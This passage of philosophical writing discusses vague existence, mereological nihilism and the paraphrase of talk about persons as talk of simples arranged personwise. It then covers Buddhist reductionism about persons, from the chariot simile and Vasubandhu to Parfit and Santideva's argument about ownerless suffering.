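David Liebesman and Matti Eklund saw a tension between Sider's claim that "there is" has many possible meanings, one of them the most natural, and his argument that it can't have several precisifications. In *Against Vague and Unnatural Existence* (2009), Sider answers that his earlier argument shows only that precisifications of "there is" can't differ by covering different objects. They might instead correspond to ways of translating whole sentences. Suppose that objects a and b stick together to degree 0.8, a borderline degree. One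 translation of "Something is composed of a and b" is false because it requires an object whose parts all stick together to at least degree 0.9. Another is true because it requires only that a and b stick together to at least degree 0.7.

Sider objects that the second translation does not seem to make the original sentence more precise, because it includes no claim that a third object exists. But he admits that he has little confidence in this judgement, and someone who thinks that no meaning of "there is" is more natural than the others could reject it. The case against vague quantifiers thus depends heavily on there being one most natural meaning. Sider believes there is one because every successful theory uses quantifiers. This shows that quantifiers are indispensable, but a critic can doubt that it establishes a single most natural meaning.

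Castillo-Gamboa also reports Jeffrey Russell's reply to the claim that a precisification of "there is" must cover everything. Requiring every precisification of "red" to apply to all red things would wrongly exclude some legitimate candidates, and the requirement on "there is" may beg the question in the same way.

### Vagueness in the world

Van Inwagen and Korman both accept that existence can be vague. Van Inwagen rejects the theory that all vagueness comes from language. On Korman's view, the counting sentence "There are exactly two concrete things" can be vague although no word in it is, just as "Kripke is a kangaroo" is false although no single word is responsible for its falsity. The counting sentence has a precise meaning, but the state of the world does not determine whether it is true.

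Lewis thought vague existence was absurd, because it seemed to require a thing that sort of exists and sort of doesn't. Korman replies that it can be vague whether there is a hammer without there being anything whose existence is vague. Possibility seems to work the same way. Ana might have had a sister, but on most views it does not follow that there is someone who might have been her sister. Korman's reply removes the apparent contradiction, but it requires a view of vagueness that Lewis and Sider reject.

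### The argument from determinate vagueness

Castillo-Gamboa thinks that even philosophers who accept vague existence should give up restricted composition. His example is a half-built chair. He claims that it is definitely vague whether the pieces of wood have a fusion, and that there is definitely no object that is a borderline fusion of them. The second claim distinguishes this case from that of a table losing a piece, where the table definitely exists.

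A claim is *open* if it isn't definitely false. Since it is vague whether the pieces have a fusion, it is open that they have none. The vagueness is itself definite, so even on the supposition that they have none, it is still open that they have one. Such a fusion could not be any of the things that exist on the supposition, because each of those is definitely not a fusion of the pieces. On the supposition, then, it is open that there is something that does not in fact exist. Since the supposition is itself open, it is open that existence is vague in this way.

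Castillo-Gamboa then argues that this can't be open. He assumes that if a claim of this kind is open because of "there is", some precisification of "there is" makes it true. He also assumes that every precisification preserves the logical truths about "there is", since a meaning with a different logic would not make that expression precise. One of those truths is that everything is something. It implies that it is not true of anything that it doesn't exist, so no precisification can make the required claim true. Unlike Sider, he does not assume that every precisification covers every object.

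He concedes that his argument does not apply to sharp cut-offs or definite objects with borderline parts. One could also deny that it is ever *definitely* vague whether some things compose something. Castillo-Gamboa finds this denial unmotivated, because we seem to know that the half-built chair is a borderline case, and most philosophers of vagueness think we can know only what is definite.

Korman can also resist the argument because he denies that a vague sentence must contain a word with several precisifications. Castillo-Gamboa finds this link between vague sentences and precisifications independently plausible, but a philosopher who locates vagueness in the world has already given a reason to doubt it. The new argument is therefore most effective against those who accept vague existence and attribute it to the vagueness of "there is".

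## Whether talk of persons can be replaced by talk of arranged simples

A nihilist thinks that a head and a handle never become a hammer, so she does not have to say when it happens. But she has to deny that there is a hammer even after the two are joined. If people have parts, she also has to deny that there is a person called Ana. Nihilists usually add that this is less drastic than it sounds, because there are still simples *arranged personwise*, meaning that they stand in the relations that would, on the ordinary view, make them a person. If we can restate everything that matters about Ana as a claim about such simples, we may lose very little by denying that she exists.

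### Why someone might be a nihilist

One argument is that ordinary composite objects have no causal work to do. When a baseball breaks a window, the atoms arranged baseballwise break it too, by acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever a baseball causes, atoms arranged baseballwise also cause.
2. Whatever atoms arranged baseballwise cause, no baseball causes.
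3. So baseballs cause nothing.
4. If baseballs cause nothing, there are no baseballs.
5. So there are no baseballs.

The second premise needs the most defence. If the ball and the atoms both broke the window, the event would be *overdetermined*, that is, it would have two causes, neither of which worked through the other. A critic can reply that some overdetermination is harmless. It would be a strange coincidence if two gunmen always fired at the same instant, but not if a ball always accompanied the atoms that make it up. The defender answers that the atoms already explain the broken glass, so we need some other reason to believe in the ball. Seeing the ball would be such a reason, but the debunking argument is meant to undermine it. The overdetermination argument therefore depends largely on the debunking argument.

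The fourth premise is also open to doubt, since having no reason to believe that something exists is different from having a reason to deny it. Some philosophers answer this doubt with the controversial principle that everything that exists has causal powers. A similar argument applies to Ana, since her atoms seem to do whatever she does. Merricks makes an exception for persons and van Inwagen for all organisms, but a strict nihilist makes no exceptions.

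*Against Parthood* (Sider 2013) defends nihilism on grounds of simplicity. Sider imagines three particles, a, b and c, in a triangle. His opponents say there is also a fourth thing, T, which has the three as parts. Both sides agree about the particles' masses, charges and positions, so ordinary evidence doesn't seem to settle whether T exists. Sider thinks we should therefore prefer the simpler theory.

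A theory can be simple by positing few objects or by using few undefined notions. Sider puts little weight on the number of objects, and Tallant (2013), in *Against mereological nihilism*, points out that nihilism isn't the simplest view by that measure anyway, since the existence monist believes in only one object, the whole world, and says that it has no parts. Sider argues that a nihilist can delete the notion "part" from her fundamental theory, along with every law about parts, and still make the same predictions. He compares this to removing absolute velocity from Newton's physics. Newton's laws of motion don't need a fact about which objects are absolutely at rest, so a theory of space and time without such facts is better.

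Sider restricts the principle to fundamental theories, so it doesn't matter that a nihilist biologist would need phrases like "arranged plantwise". Tallant replies that physics needs such phrases too. The molecule alanine comes in two mirror-image forms, which absorb left- and right-handed circularly polarised light to different degrees. He says the nihilist must mention simples arranged in the left-handed or right-handed way to predict what the light will do, so she has only replaced one notion with another. Brenner (2015) suggests in *Mereological Nihilism and the Special Arrangement Question* that Sider would deny that these notions are fundamental. This seems a reasonable answer, because a theory that specifies where all the particles are already specifies which form the molecule has.

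Smid, in *'Identity' as a mereological term*, argues that a theory with parts could be the simpler one, since it can define "x is identical to y" as "x is part of y and y is part of x" and so doesn't need identity as an undefined notion. Sider had already considered this move and thought it would complicate the laws of logic and bring back the laws about parts. Philosophers also disagree about whether having fewer undefined notions makes a theory more likely to be true. Finocchiaro (2020) describes a popular position on which positing fewer *kinds* of thing counts in a theory's favour but using fewer undefined notions does not. He argues that preferring fewer kinds leads to a restricted preference for fewer undefined notions, which would help Sider.

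The simplicity argument is at best a tiebreaker, and it fails if there is evidence for composite objects. Sider denies that perception provides any. Suppose the atomic theory implied that tables are not solid. It would be irrational to reject the theory because your kitchen table looks solid, even if the scientific case for the theory were only slightly stronger than the case against it. Similarly, Sider thinks that once we take nihilism seriously, seeming to see composite objects no longer counts against it. A naive realist about perception will reject the comparison.

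### From "there is a table" to "there are simples arranged tablewise"

In logical notation, "There is a table" is ∃x Table(x), which means that some single thing is a table. The nihilist makes two changes. She first replaces "some single thing" with "some things", using a *plural quantifier*, written ∃xx. It works like the phrase "there are some people who" and, like van Inwagen's "the xs", does not treat the many things as one. She then replaces "is a table" with "are arranged tablewise", and adds that the things are simples:

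∃xx (the xx are simples ∧ the xx are arranged tablewise)

The predicate "are arranged tablewise" applies to the simples collectively, so no single simple is arranged tablewise. In the same way, students can surround a library together without any one of them surrounding it. "Are tired" is different, because if the students are tired, each student is tired.

Nihilists disagree about whether ordinary sentences such as "There is a chair" are true. Sider imagines a god, Nihilo, who creates only particles and arranges some of them into minions. The minions are too slow to follow particle physics, so he teaches them to say "There is a chair" whenever some particles are arranged chairwise. Sider calls what they say then *correct*. It may be false, but it is as useful as a truth, and a minion who follows correct directions will find the right train stop. It may even be true, if "There is a chair"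 in the minions' language just means that some particles are arranged chairwise. Sider thinks English speakers may be in the same position, and he leaves open whether ordinary English sentences about tables are true or merely correct.

### Sentences about persons

It may not matter much if there are no tables, but people's pains and injuries do matter. A nihilist could paraphrase sentences about people using phrases such as "arranged Ana-wise". This phrase is like "arranged Everest-wise", which van Inwagen can use without believing in Mount Everest, according to Noonan in *The Challenge to Nihilism*.

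| Ordinary sentence | Paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Ana is in pain. | Some simples are arranged Ana-wise, and together they are in pain. |
| Ana was harmed. | Some simples were arranged Ana-wise, and something made things go worse for them together, or for later simples that continued the arrangement. |
| Two people were harmed. | Some simples were arranged personwise and harmed together, and so were some other simples, with no simple belonging to both groups. |
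| They (Ana and Ben) touched each other. | Some simples were arranged Ana-wise, some were arranged Ben-wise, and simples from each arrangement were in contact. |

The paraphrase of "Ana is in pain" preserves the pain, and pain is an obvious reason for concern. It preserves the number of pains only if the simples are in pain collectively. If each simple were in pain, a headache would be an enormous number of pains, and a heavier person's headache would include more of them. But the paraphrase still ascribes the pain to many things, whereas the ordinary sentence ascribes it to one.

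Harm complicates the paraphrase because it usually takes time. Suppose someone poisons Ana in March and she falls ill in June. By June, other simples will have replaced many of those that were arranged Ana-wise in March. The nihilist must then explain what makes the June simples a continuation of the same arrangement. Otherwise the paraphrase describes harm to one lot of simples and illness in another. The paraphrase captures our reason for concern if we care only about the illness, but we may also think that the poisoner owes *Ana* compensation. No simple is owed anything, and the simples that receive the money in August may never have been ill, so the claim to compensation must depend on the continuing arrangement. Buddhists who deny that persons ultimately exist face the same problem.

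The sentence "Two people were harmed" shows how much counting depends on boundaries. A nihilist might paraphrase it as "Some simples arranged personwise were harmed, and so were some simples arranged personwise that are not exactly the same ones." This is too weak, because the problem of the many would make it true even if only Ana was hurt. All of her simples are arranged personwise, and so are all of them except one at the tip of a hair, so the paraphrase would count two victims. Karen Bennett, whom Tallant quotes, notes that a believer in composition has many overlapping objects here, while the nihilist has many overlapping cases of the same arrangement.

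The paraphrase in the table avoids this by requiring that no simple belong to both groups. To say that *exactly* two people were harmed, the nihilist can add that any harmed simples arranged personwise share a simple with one of those groups. This gives the right total for people with separate bodies. Conjoined twins are harder, because they are two people and some tissue seems to belong to both. A nihilist could let the groups overlap a little, but she would have to explain why a large overlap means one person and a small overlap can mean two. She can keep the ordinary count only by deciding which differences between selections of simples affect how many people there are.

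### Whether many simples can share one pain

The paraphrase of "Ana is in pain" requires that many simples can be in pain together although none of them is in pain on its own. Van Inwagen thinks simples cannot think together in this way. As Sider reads him, he allows that "There is a table" requires only suitably arranged particles, but holds that "I am thinking" requires a single thing that thinks. If he is right and anyone with parts ever thinks, nihilism is false. The same reasoning would plausibly apply to pain.

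This view is attractive. If Ana has a toothache and Ben hears a bell, it doesn't follow that anyone feels a toothache while hearing a bell. If Ana has both experiences, they belong to a single conscious episode. It seems natural to explain the difference by the number of subjects, two in the first case and one in the second. Many simples would apparently be like Ana and Ben in the first case, but there would be more of them.

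Sider replies that the states of many particles could account for the unity of an experience. The particles arranged Ana-wise might be related to one another in a way that makes the toothache and the sound belong together, but not be related in that way to the particles arranged Ben-wise. This reply doesn't require materialism, because someone who thinks pain is something over and above physics could say it is an extra relation among many particles instead of an extra property of one thing.

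Sider's reply shows that we can't simply infer one experiencer from one experience. Ana can be certain that there is pain without being certain that a single object has it. But Sider doesn't explain how the relation between the particles produces a unified experience, so a critic who finds joint feeling unintelligible still doesn't know how to understand it. The critic has a similar problem. If Ana is one object with many parts, the critic still has to explain how what goes on in those parts gives her one experience, and saying that they compose her doesn't explain this.

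A nihilist who thinks that pain is fundamental also faces a technical difficulty. A relation like "is heavier than" always holds between two things, but the number of simples arranged Ana-wise changes with every breath, so no relation with a fixed number of places would fit all of Ana's pains. The nihilist could instead use a collective predicate that applies to any number of things, like "surround", but her fundamental theory would then need plural predicates, which Sider thinks would make it less simple. He doubts that properties like pain are fundamental, but accepts that they would be a challenge for nihilism if they were.

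If some simples jointly feel Ana's toothache, it should also be possible to ask which ones are inside the boundary. The simples in her phone presumably aren't, and perhaps those in her teeth aren't either.

### Talking about several people at once

The nihilist can paraphrase "Ana and Ben touched each other" by using a separate plural variable for each of the two arrangements. "Some people at the party touched only each other" is harder. An ordinary speaker can use one plural variable for these people and say that anyone touched by one of them is another of them. But the nihilist already uses a plural variable for each person, so she now seems to need a plural of plurals. In *Plurals and Simples*, Uzquiano (2004) considers whether plural reference and plural quantification are enough to paraphrase every ordinary statement about composite objects.

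One solution is to pool everyone's simples and look for the personwise arrangements within the pool. The nihilist could say that there are some simples such that, whenever some of them are arranged personwise, any other simples arranged personwise that they touch are also in the pool. This works if the pool contains exactly the arrangements she meant to talk about. But suppose four tiles, A, B, C and D, form a ring in which each touches its two neighbours, and any two touching tiles count as a pair. The pairs AB and CD use all four tiles, and so do the pairs BC and DA. If we pool the tiles, we can't tell which two pairs someone meant.

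Since people rarely overlap, pooling probably works for most sentences about them. Pooling is less promising for sentences about overlapping things, such as several of the eight candidate boundaries around Ana. For these, the nihilist could introduce a new kind of quantifier for pluralities of pluralities, or use sets. Sider is prepared to accept sets, because features such as openness in the geometry of curved spacetime seem to apply to infinitely many points together, and mathematics requires sets anyway. He even allows that ordinary objects might be sets. This would give the nihilist a single thing to call "Ana", but it would not privilege her boundary, since the simples in Ana and her phone together also form a set.

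Thunder argues that nihilists have never given a general way to paraphrase claims about constitution, such as the claim that a piece of clay constitutes a statue. He proposes one that relates more and less specific ways of being arranged, somewhat as scarlet is a more specific way of being red. Anyone who thinks that a body constitutes a person without being identical to her would need a paraphrase of this sort. *How Composites Could Have Been Indispensable* argues that there could be a scenario in which no paraphrase could eliminate composite objects. This is weaker than claiming that they are indispensable in our world, but it suggests that whether paraphrase succeeds depends partly on what the world is like.

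### If there are no simples

All these paraphrases mention simples, so they are all false if matter is gunk. "There are simples arranged Ana-wise" would then be as false as "There are simples arranged unicornwise". Sider accepts this consequence and holds that a nihilist can't even call ordinary talk of tables correct in a gunky world, because the rules for such talk depend on simples. He concludes that nihilists have to deny that there is any gunk.

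Sider rejects an argument from the history of physics that matter has no smallest parts. Physicists thought they had found the smallest particles when they reached molecules, then atoms, then protons, neutrons and electrons, and were mistaken each time, so perhaps quarks have parts too, and so on forever. Sider thinks four cases are too few to support a conclusion about infinitely many. He compares the argument to inferring that there are infinitely many people because, for everyone we have observed, there is someone taller. He takes more seriously Frank Arntzenius's suggestion that physics might be simpler if space itself were gunky, with every region containing smaller ones, since the laws of nature don't seem to depend on whether a region includes its own surface. Sider has no specific reply to this, but says the benefit would have to outweigh the disadvantage of a fundamental notion of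 parthood. He calls his case for nihilism tentative.

Another objection, which Sider himself published in 1993, requires only that gunk be *possible*. Metaphysical claims are usually thought to be necessarily true if they are true at all. So if gunk is possible, nihilism isn't necessarily true, and therefore isn't true. Sider now replies that one could equally assume that nihilism is possible and conclude that it is true. He also argues that a metaphysical claim counts as necessary simply because it is a true claim of that type, so one would have to show that nihilism is actually false before one could show that gunk is possible. Only the second reply depends on a controversial theory of necessity, and the first seems enough to return the burden of proof to the objector.

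Even if physicists never find gunk, the paraphrases are odd because they make the truth of "Ana is in pain" depend on whether matter has simples. If physicists discovered that electrons divide without end, it would be strange to conclude that the sentence had been no better than a story about unicorns. What makes it worth saying seems to involve how Ana's cells are organised, which would be the same whether or not the divisions stopped.

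### When simples are arranged personwise

The remaining challenge concerns the word "personwise". Bennett observed that if believers in tables should say when some simples compose a table, nihilists should say when some simples are arranged tablewise. She added that she was not claiming that nihilists were worse off, but Tallant does claim this. He argues that nihilists have no good answer to their problem, which he calls the *special arrangement question*.

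Tallant considers three answers. On the first, which he develops from remarks by Rosen and Dorr, simples are arranged housewise if they behave as they would if they composed a house. On the second, from Merricks, atoms are arranged statuewise if they have the properties and relations that would make them compose a statue, if there were statues. The third is van Inwagen's. He calls a region a "chair-receptacle" if people who believe in chairs think it contains one, and simples are arranged chairwise if they fill a chair-receptacle and meet certain other conditions.

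Tallant's objection begins with Saul Kripke's claim that, because there are no unicorns, we cannot say what it would have taken for there to be any. No one ever settled what "unicorn" applies to by pointing at a unicorn. Likewise, if there are no cats, no one has ever pointed at a cat, so "how these simples would be arranged if they composed a cat" has no definite meaning. The same would be true of persons.

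Brenner replies that if we couldn't use the word "unicorn" in a description because there are no unicorns, we couldn't speak of drawings of unicorns, and there clearly are such drawings (or simples arranged like them). Noonan adds that van Inwagen's answer relies on what people *believe*. We can have beliefs about unicorns, such as Kripke's belief that there are none, so a nihilist can speak of a region that people believe to contain a cat. These replies seem to refute the objection about meaning. But Noonan acknowledges that we can still ask what about the simples in a region leads people to say that a table is there.

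Brenner explains why the boundary of a person need not be conventional even if people's beliefs define what counts as personwise. A nihilist can use beliefs merely to pick out an arrangement, much as someone might pick out a colour by pointing to a sample. The arrangement itself can still be objective, since simples could have been arranged dogwise before anyone existed to have beliefs about dogs. This leaves open whether anything other than our beliefs makes such an arrangement more important than others.

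Brenner and Noonan also deny that the nihilist must give a single answer for every kind of object. Noonan thinks the general question may not make sense, and Brenner says that one can explain "tablewise" by pointing to a table and "pigwise" by pointing to a pig. This is a reasonable response to the general question, but it is less helpful for persons, because we cannot learn by pointing at Ana whether the simples in her pacemaker are among those arranged personwise.

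Tallant also presents the nihilist with a dilemma. If she did find a condition that simples meet in exactly the cases where we ordinarily think there is a person, a believer in composition could say that simples compose a person if and only if they meet that condition. The nihilist would then have answered the special composition question for her opponent, at least for persons. Noonan replies that this does not affect the reasons for denying composition. A good definition of "tablewise", for example, would not answer van Inwagen's argument about bonding or Sider's argument from simplicity.

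Noonan is right that an account of arrangement does not refute nihilism. But Tallant's dilemma does show how much both sides have to explain. Brenner points out that a believer in tables also needs to talk about arrangement, because she will want to say that some simples compose a table *because* they are arranged tablewise. The nihilist leaves out only the claim that the simples compose a table. She has the advantage that "arranged personwise" can be vague in the way "bald" is, without making it vague how many objects there are.

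If a surgeon switches off Ana's pacemaker, the nihilist and the believer in composition both have to decide whether the pacemaker was inside a person's boundary or next to it. They could appeal to the same facts, such as which simples hold together, keep each other working or jointly feel pain. If those facts don't settle where the boundary is, counting Ana as an additional object won't settle it either.

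## Buddhist reductionism: persons as conventionally real

Buddhist philosophers have long held a view close to the nihilist's. On their account, "Ana" is a convenient name for a changing collection of elements of five kinds, the *skandhas* or aggregates: the physical, feelings, ideas, dispositions and consciousness. Four of the five kinds are mental, which makes one of the nihilist's problems easier. The nihilist had to explain how many simples could share a pain that none of them feels alone, but the Buddhist already counts feelings among the elements. Buddhists also offer a reason why people group the elements as they do.

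### The chariot

The best-known illustration comes from *The Questions of King Milinda*, a dialogue between a Greek king of Bactria and a Buddhist monk. The monk says that people call him Nāgasena, but this is only "a designation in common use" and implies no permanent individual. The king asks who, in that case, receives the monks' robes and food, and whether killing Nāgasena would be murder. He then asks whether Nāgasena is the hair, the nails, the brain, or any of the five aggregates. Nāgasena says no each time, and also denies that he is all the aggregates combined or anything outside them. The king concludes that "Nāgasena" is an empty sound.

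Nāgasena asks the king how he travelled there, and the king says he came in a chariot. Nāgasena then asks whether the chariot is the pole, the axle, the wheels, all the parts together, or something outside them. The king says it is none of these, and Nāgasena accuses him of lying about the chariot. The king protests that he told the truth, because people use the word "chariot" when a pole, an axle, wheels and other parts are present. Nāgasena replies that people use the name "Nāgasena" in the same way.

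Most later Buddhists drew a stronger conclusion, which they applied to persons as well as chariots:

1. Any two real things are either identical or distinct.
2. The chariot is not identical with its parts.
3. The chariot is not distinct from its parts either.
4. So the chariot is not, strictly speaking, real.

*The Opening Debate in the Milindapañha* (Anālayo, 2021) translates a Chinese version of the dialogue that contains a reason for the second premise. In this version, the king denies that the wooden parts are the chariot when they lie together off to one side. Since the same parts can exist without a chariot, the chariot can't be the parts. The third premise is harder to defend, because someone who believes in chariots can say that a chariot is distinct from its parts but overlaps all of them. We would then not expect to find the chariot outside its parts, just as we don't expect to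 find a necklace apart from its pearls.

Anālayo doubts that the simile originally had this purpose. In the Chinese version, Nāgasena never denies that persons exist. The statement that "there is no person to be found here" appears only in the Pāli version, and Anālayo thinks someone added it later. One sign is that the Pāli king first objects that denying persons makes no sense, then himself argues that no Nāgasena can be found. The simile comes from an earlier discourse, in which a nun called Vajirā uses it to explain what the word "being" refers to. Following the scholar Dhammadinnā, Anālayo thinks Vajirā was not claiming that beings ultimately don't exist. If they are right, the denial of wholes comes more from later philosophers than from the earliest texts.

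### Two kinds of truth

Vasubandhu, who lived in the fourth or fifth century CE, was one of those philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory of Two Truths in India* explains the test for what is merely conventionally real in his *Abhidharmakośa*, or *Treasury of the Abhidharma*. A thing is merely conventionally real if we stop having the idea of it when it is broken up or analysed in thought. A pot can be broken up with a hammer, and Vasubandhu's own commentary says that we have no cognition of a pot when it is in pieces, as translated in The Wisdom Experience's *The Two Truths in Indian Buddhism*. Dividing water only produces smaller amounts of water, so we have to remove its shape and other properties in thought until nothing remains that we would think of as water.

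Whatever passes the test is ultimately real. For the Sarvāstivāda, the school whose doctrines the *Treasury* summarises, this includes atoms and momentary events of consciousness. They have an intrinsic nature, meaning that they don't get their character from parts or from anyone's concepts.

The test alone does not show that pots are unreal, since anyone who believes in pots agrees that smashing a pot destroys it. To conclude that the pot was never ultimately real, Vasubandhu also has to assume that a thing which owes its nature to its parts is real only in a lesser sense. A believer in composition would deny this, and may think that Ana depends entirely on her cells but exists as fully as they do.

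Mark Siderits, a philosopher who has reconstructed Buddhist arguments in modern terms, defines two kinds of truth in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Buddha*. A statement is *ultimately true* if it correctly describes how some ultimately real things are arranged. A conceptual fiction is something we accept as real only because it is useful to have a single name for many things. A statement is *conventionally true* if, given how the ultimately real things are arranged, it would correctly describe certain conceptual fictions, supposing they also existed.

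"Ana is in pain" is conventionally true if the right series of elements includes a feeling of pain, because that is what we would expect if Ana existed and were in pain. "Ana is a teapot" is not even conventionally true. The definition resembles one of the nihilist's accounts of "arranged personwise", and Tallant's objection about unicorns would apply to it too.

### Why "person" is not an arbitrary grouping

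Siderits thinks it is useful to treat a causal series of elements as one person because this leads to more happiness and less suffering overall. For example, if Ana's present elements identify with the elements that will exist in thirty years, she is less likely to smoke, and there will be less pain later. So when Siderits calls persons conventionally real, he does not mean that we could just as well have chosen differently, as with driving on the left, though the word "conventional" can suggest this in everyday English.

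A different grouping would not work as well. Suppose Ana's present elements identified instead with the future elements of Ben, who lives in another city. Her giving up smoking would do nothing for his lungs. The grouping we use works better because her smoking today causes illness later in her own series, whatever anyone thinks about persons. The convention is to count the series as one thing. Siderits says we do this because of our interests and cognitive limitations, so a being that could keep track of every element might not need the word "person".

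On this account, a person's boundary is conventional because its privilege depends on what is useful to us, but facts about causation limit which boundaries are useful. Sources differ somewhat on how firm those facts are. Siderits treats the causal series as part of the ultimate truth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causation, along with wholes and continua, among the things the Sarvāstivāda considered mental constructions. If causation is a mental construction, the reason for the grouping is itself partly conventional.

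Usefulness is also a less clear guide to Ana's boundary at a single moment. She has good reason to look after the pacemaker as if it were part of her, but she may have the same reason to look after her phone if she needs it to call an ambulance. Siderits's example concerns why someone should care about her future, not which of the eight candidate boundaries to draw around Ana now.

### Vasubandhu's argument against the Personalists

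The Pudgalavāda, or Personalist, schools of Buddhism held that persons were more than a useful fiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pudgalavada Buddhist Philosophy* describes these schools as one of the dominant traditions of Buddhism in India. They had an obvious motive for their view, since Buddhists believed that people are reborn and experience the results of what they did in earlier lives, and this seems unjust unless the same person is present in both lives. The Personalists held that a real person exists "depending upon" the aggregates, but is neither the same as them nor distinct from them.

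Vasubandhu devoted the last chapter of his commentary to arguing that no Buddhist should accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu* sets out his reasoning. He holds that we know what is real through perception or inference. We perceive colours, sounds and other sensory objects, mental objects, and the mind itself, and we can infer that we have eyes and ears. But he thinks nothing we perceive lets us infer that a person exists beyond these things.

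Vasubandhu also holds that everything real has causes and effects, and asks the Personalists what causes the person. If nothing does, they have adopted the eternal self that Buddhists reject. If the aggregates do, the person must change whenever the aggregates change, and so can't explain how someone stays the same through those changes. If the Personalists mean only that we form the *idea* of a person in dependence on the aggregates, he agrees. We form the idea of milk in the same way, by combining a white colour, a taste and a smell. In his view, only these sensory impressions are real.

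The Personalists answered that nobody can express how the person is related to the aggregates. Vasubandhu objected that they also claimed to perceive the person. He argued that if we can perceive something without being able to say whether it is distinct from everything else we perceive, we can no longer rely on perception to learn what exists. Other Buddhists found the Personalists' answer paradoxical, since anyone who calls the relation inexpressible has already said something about it.

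Vasubandhu also had to explain memory without a person who remembers. On his account, Ana can remember her tenth birthday without any person lasting from then until now, because the aggregates that existed then caused her present ones and left an imprint on her present consciousness.

Vasubandhu's question about causes is a serious problem for anyone who believes in an unchanging person. It is less of a problem for someone who thinks Ana is a whole that gains and loses parts, since that view already accepts that Ana changes. Vasubandhu would reply that nothing real lasts for more than a moment, but he needs separate arguments for that.

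Scholars still disagree about how far Vasubandhu meant to reduce persons to their elements. Fletcher (2024) contrasts Siderits's reading, on which only the elements ultimately exist, with Itsuki Hayashi's, on which persons are "weakly emergent" and do not reduce to the elements in that way. Hayashi's reading would leave more room for persons in the theory than the comparison with milk suggests.

### Parfit's reductionism

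In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit quoted Vasubandhu's chapter to show that his own theory was not peculiar to the West. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Parfit on theories of personal identity*, Parfit's reductionism holds that the existence of persons is not a further fact beyond the physical and psychological facts. An immaterial soul would be such a further fact.

One of Parfit's (1987) arguments uses a range of imaginary cases he calls the Physical Spectrum. In each case, a future person has some proportion of the cells in Parfit's brain and body, and exact duplicates replace the rest. The proportion runs from all to none, but the resulting person is always just like him. Most people are inclined to say that the person is still Parfit even when none of his cells remain. People often react similarly to a series that changes his psychology but not his body. Lecture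 notes from MIT OpenCourseWare conclude that either kind of continuity is apparently enough for him to survive without the other.

The Combined Spectrum removes both. Here the replacement cells are not duplicates, and his memories and character change along with them, until at the far end the person is just like Greta Garbo. Parfit thinks this person is obviously not him. According to Pomona College's *Parfit’s combined spectrum*, he was arguing against Bernard Williams's claim that questions about personal identity must have determinate answers. Ana would still be Ana if she lost 1% of her cells and memories, but not if she lost all of them. Halfway along, we could know exactly which cells and memories were original and still have no answer to whether the person was Ana, and Parfit thinks there is nothing further to find out.

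This is a sorites series like the one that ends with a hammer, and someone who believes in souls can resist it in the same way, by saying that Ana's soul departs at an exact point that nobody can detect. The spectrum makes this seem unlikely, since a single cell would have to determine whether her soul departs, but it does not rule it out.

Siderits (1997), in *Buddhist reductionism*, discusses the objection that the Buddhists were eliminativists and that Parfit therefore misunderstood them. A reductionist about persons says that persons exist and consist in other things, while an eliminativist says that persons do not exist. Buddhists distinguish conventional from ultimate truth, so they can hold something like both views by saying that persons exist conventionally but not ultimately. Parfit has only one kind of truth, and persons exist in his theory. He also does not need to deny that brains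 and cells exist, whereas Vasubandhu's test counts against the existence of any whole.

The two views also differ about the easy cases. For Parfit, "Is this person Ana?" lacks an answer only in the middle of the spectrum. The Buddha taught that the person in one life and the person in the next are neither the same nor different, and Siderits interprets this as rejecting the question. Asking whether two persons are the same assumes that persons ultimately exist, just as asking whether a burnt-out fire went north or south assumes that the fire still exists. On this interpretation, the question has no ultimate answer even when Ana has lost only a single cell, although it is conventionally true that she is still Ana.

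### Suffering without an owner

If persons are only conventionally real, a person may seem to have no good reason to care more about her own pain than about someone else's. The classic argument for this conclusion is in the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a poem by the eighth-century Indian monk Śāntideva. In the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom's paraphrase of the opening steps, Śāntideva asks what is so special about me that I protect myself and not others, since everyone dislikes suffering. If I say I am protecting my future self, he answers that my future self is a different entity from my present self. If I say that each suffering is for its owner to prevent, he answers that the hand protects the foot even though the foot's pain does not belong to the hand.

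The poem then makes a more general argument:

1. A series of moments or a collection of elements is not ultimately real.
2. So there is ultimately no person to whom any suffering belongs.
3. So either we ought to prevent everyone's suffering or we have no reason to prevent any.
4. Everyone agrees that we ought to prevent suffering.
5. So we ought to prevent it wherever it occurs.

Śāntideva may not have written the passages on ownerless suffering. Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) note that they are missing from an earlier version of the poem and appear to be the work of an anonymous editor.

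Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, objected in *Altruism and Reality* (1998) that the argument undermines altruism along with egoism. A pain is always somebody's pain, and if there are no selves, there are no others to care about. Love of All Wisdom's *Of anatman and altruism* (2011) presents the problem as a dilemma. If the self isn't real enough for Ana to give her own pain priority, why think suffering is real enough to be worth preventing? If we start instead from the conventional truth, Ana and Ben both exist, and it matters to Ana which of them is in pain.

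Vasubandhu's theory of experience offers an answer to the claim that pain needs a subject. He thinks that a moment of awareness is a single event that takes on the shape of its object, though it seems to divide into someone who is aware and something she is aware of. A pain could similarly occur without anyone having it. *The ātman and its negation* quotes verses in which Vajirā says that "only suffering comes into existence". If Vasubandhu's theory is true, ownerless pain is coherent, but this doesn't yet explain why such pain would be bad.

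Siderits defended Śāntideva in *The Reality of Altruism* (2000), and his account of convention can be used to answer the dilemma. We treat a series as a person because this reduces suffering overall, counting the suffering in every series. It would be odd to justify the convention by the total amount of pain and then use it as a reason to ignore most of that pain. Ana's special concern for herself would be legitimate as far as it helps, for example because she is best placed to look after her own lungs. Similarly, a hand protects a foot partly because an injured foot causes trouble for the whole body, and the connection between Ana and Ben is much weaker. This explains why it is efficient for Ana to look after herself first, but it does not make Ben's pain any less bad. The answer still assumes that pain is bad wherever it occurs, which an egoist could reject without believing in a self.

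Williams conceded that Śāntideva could avoid the absurd consequences by treating the person as a conventional truth that does not reduce to the elements. In *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, Wetlesen (2002) points out that Williams seems to assume such a person would have to be individualistic. If a convention privileges the boundary around a person, people could perhaps adopt one that connects them more closely with others. But then the case for altruism would depend on reasons to change the convention, and the non-existence of the self would not be enough.

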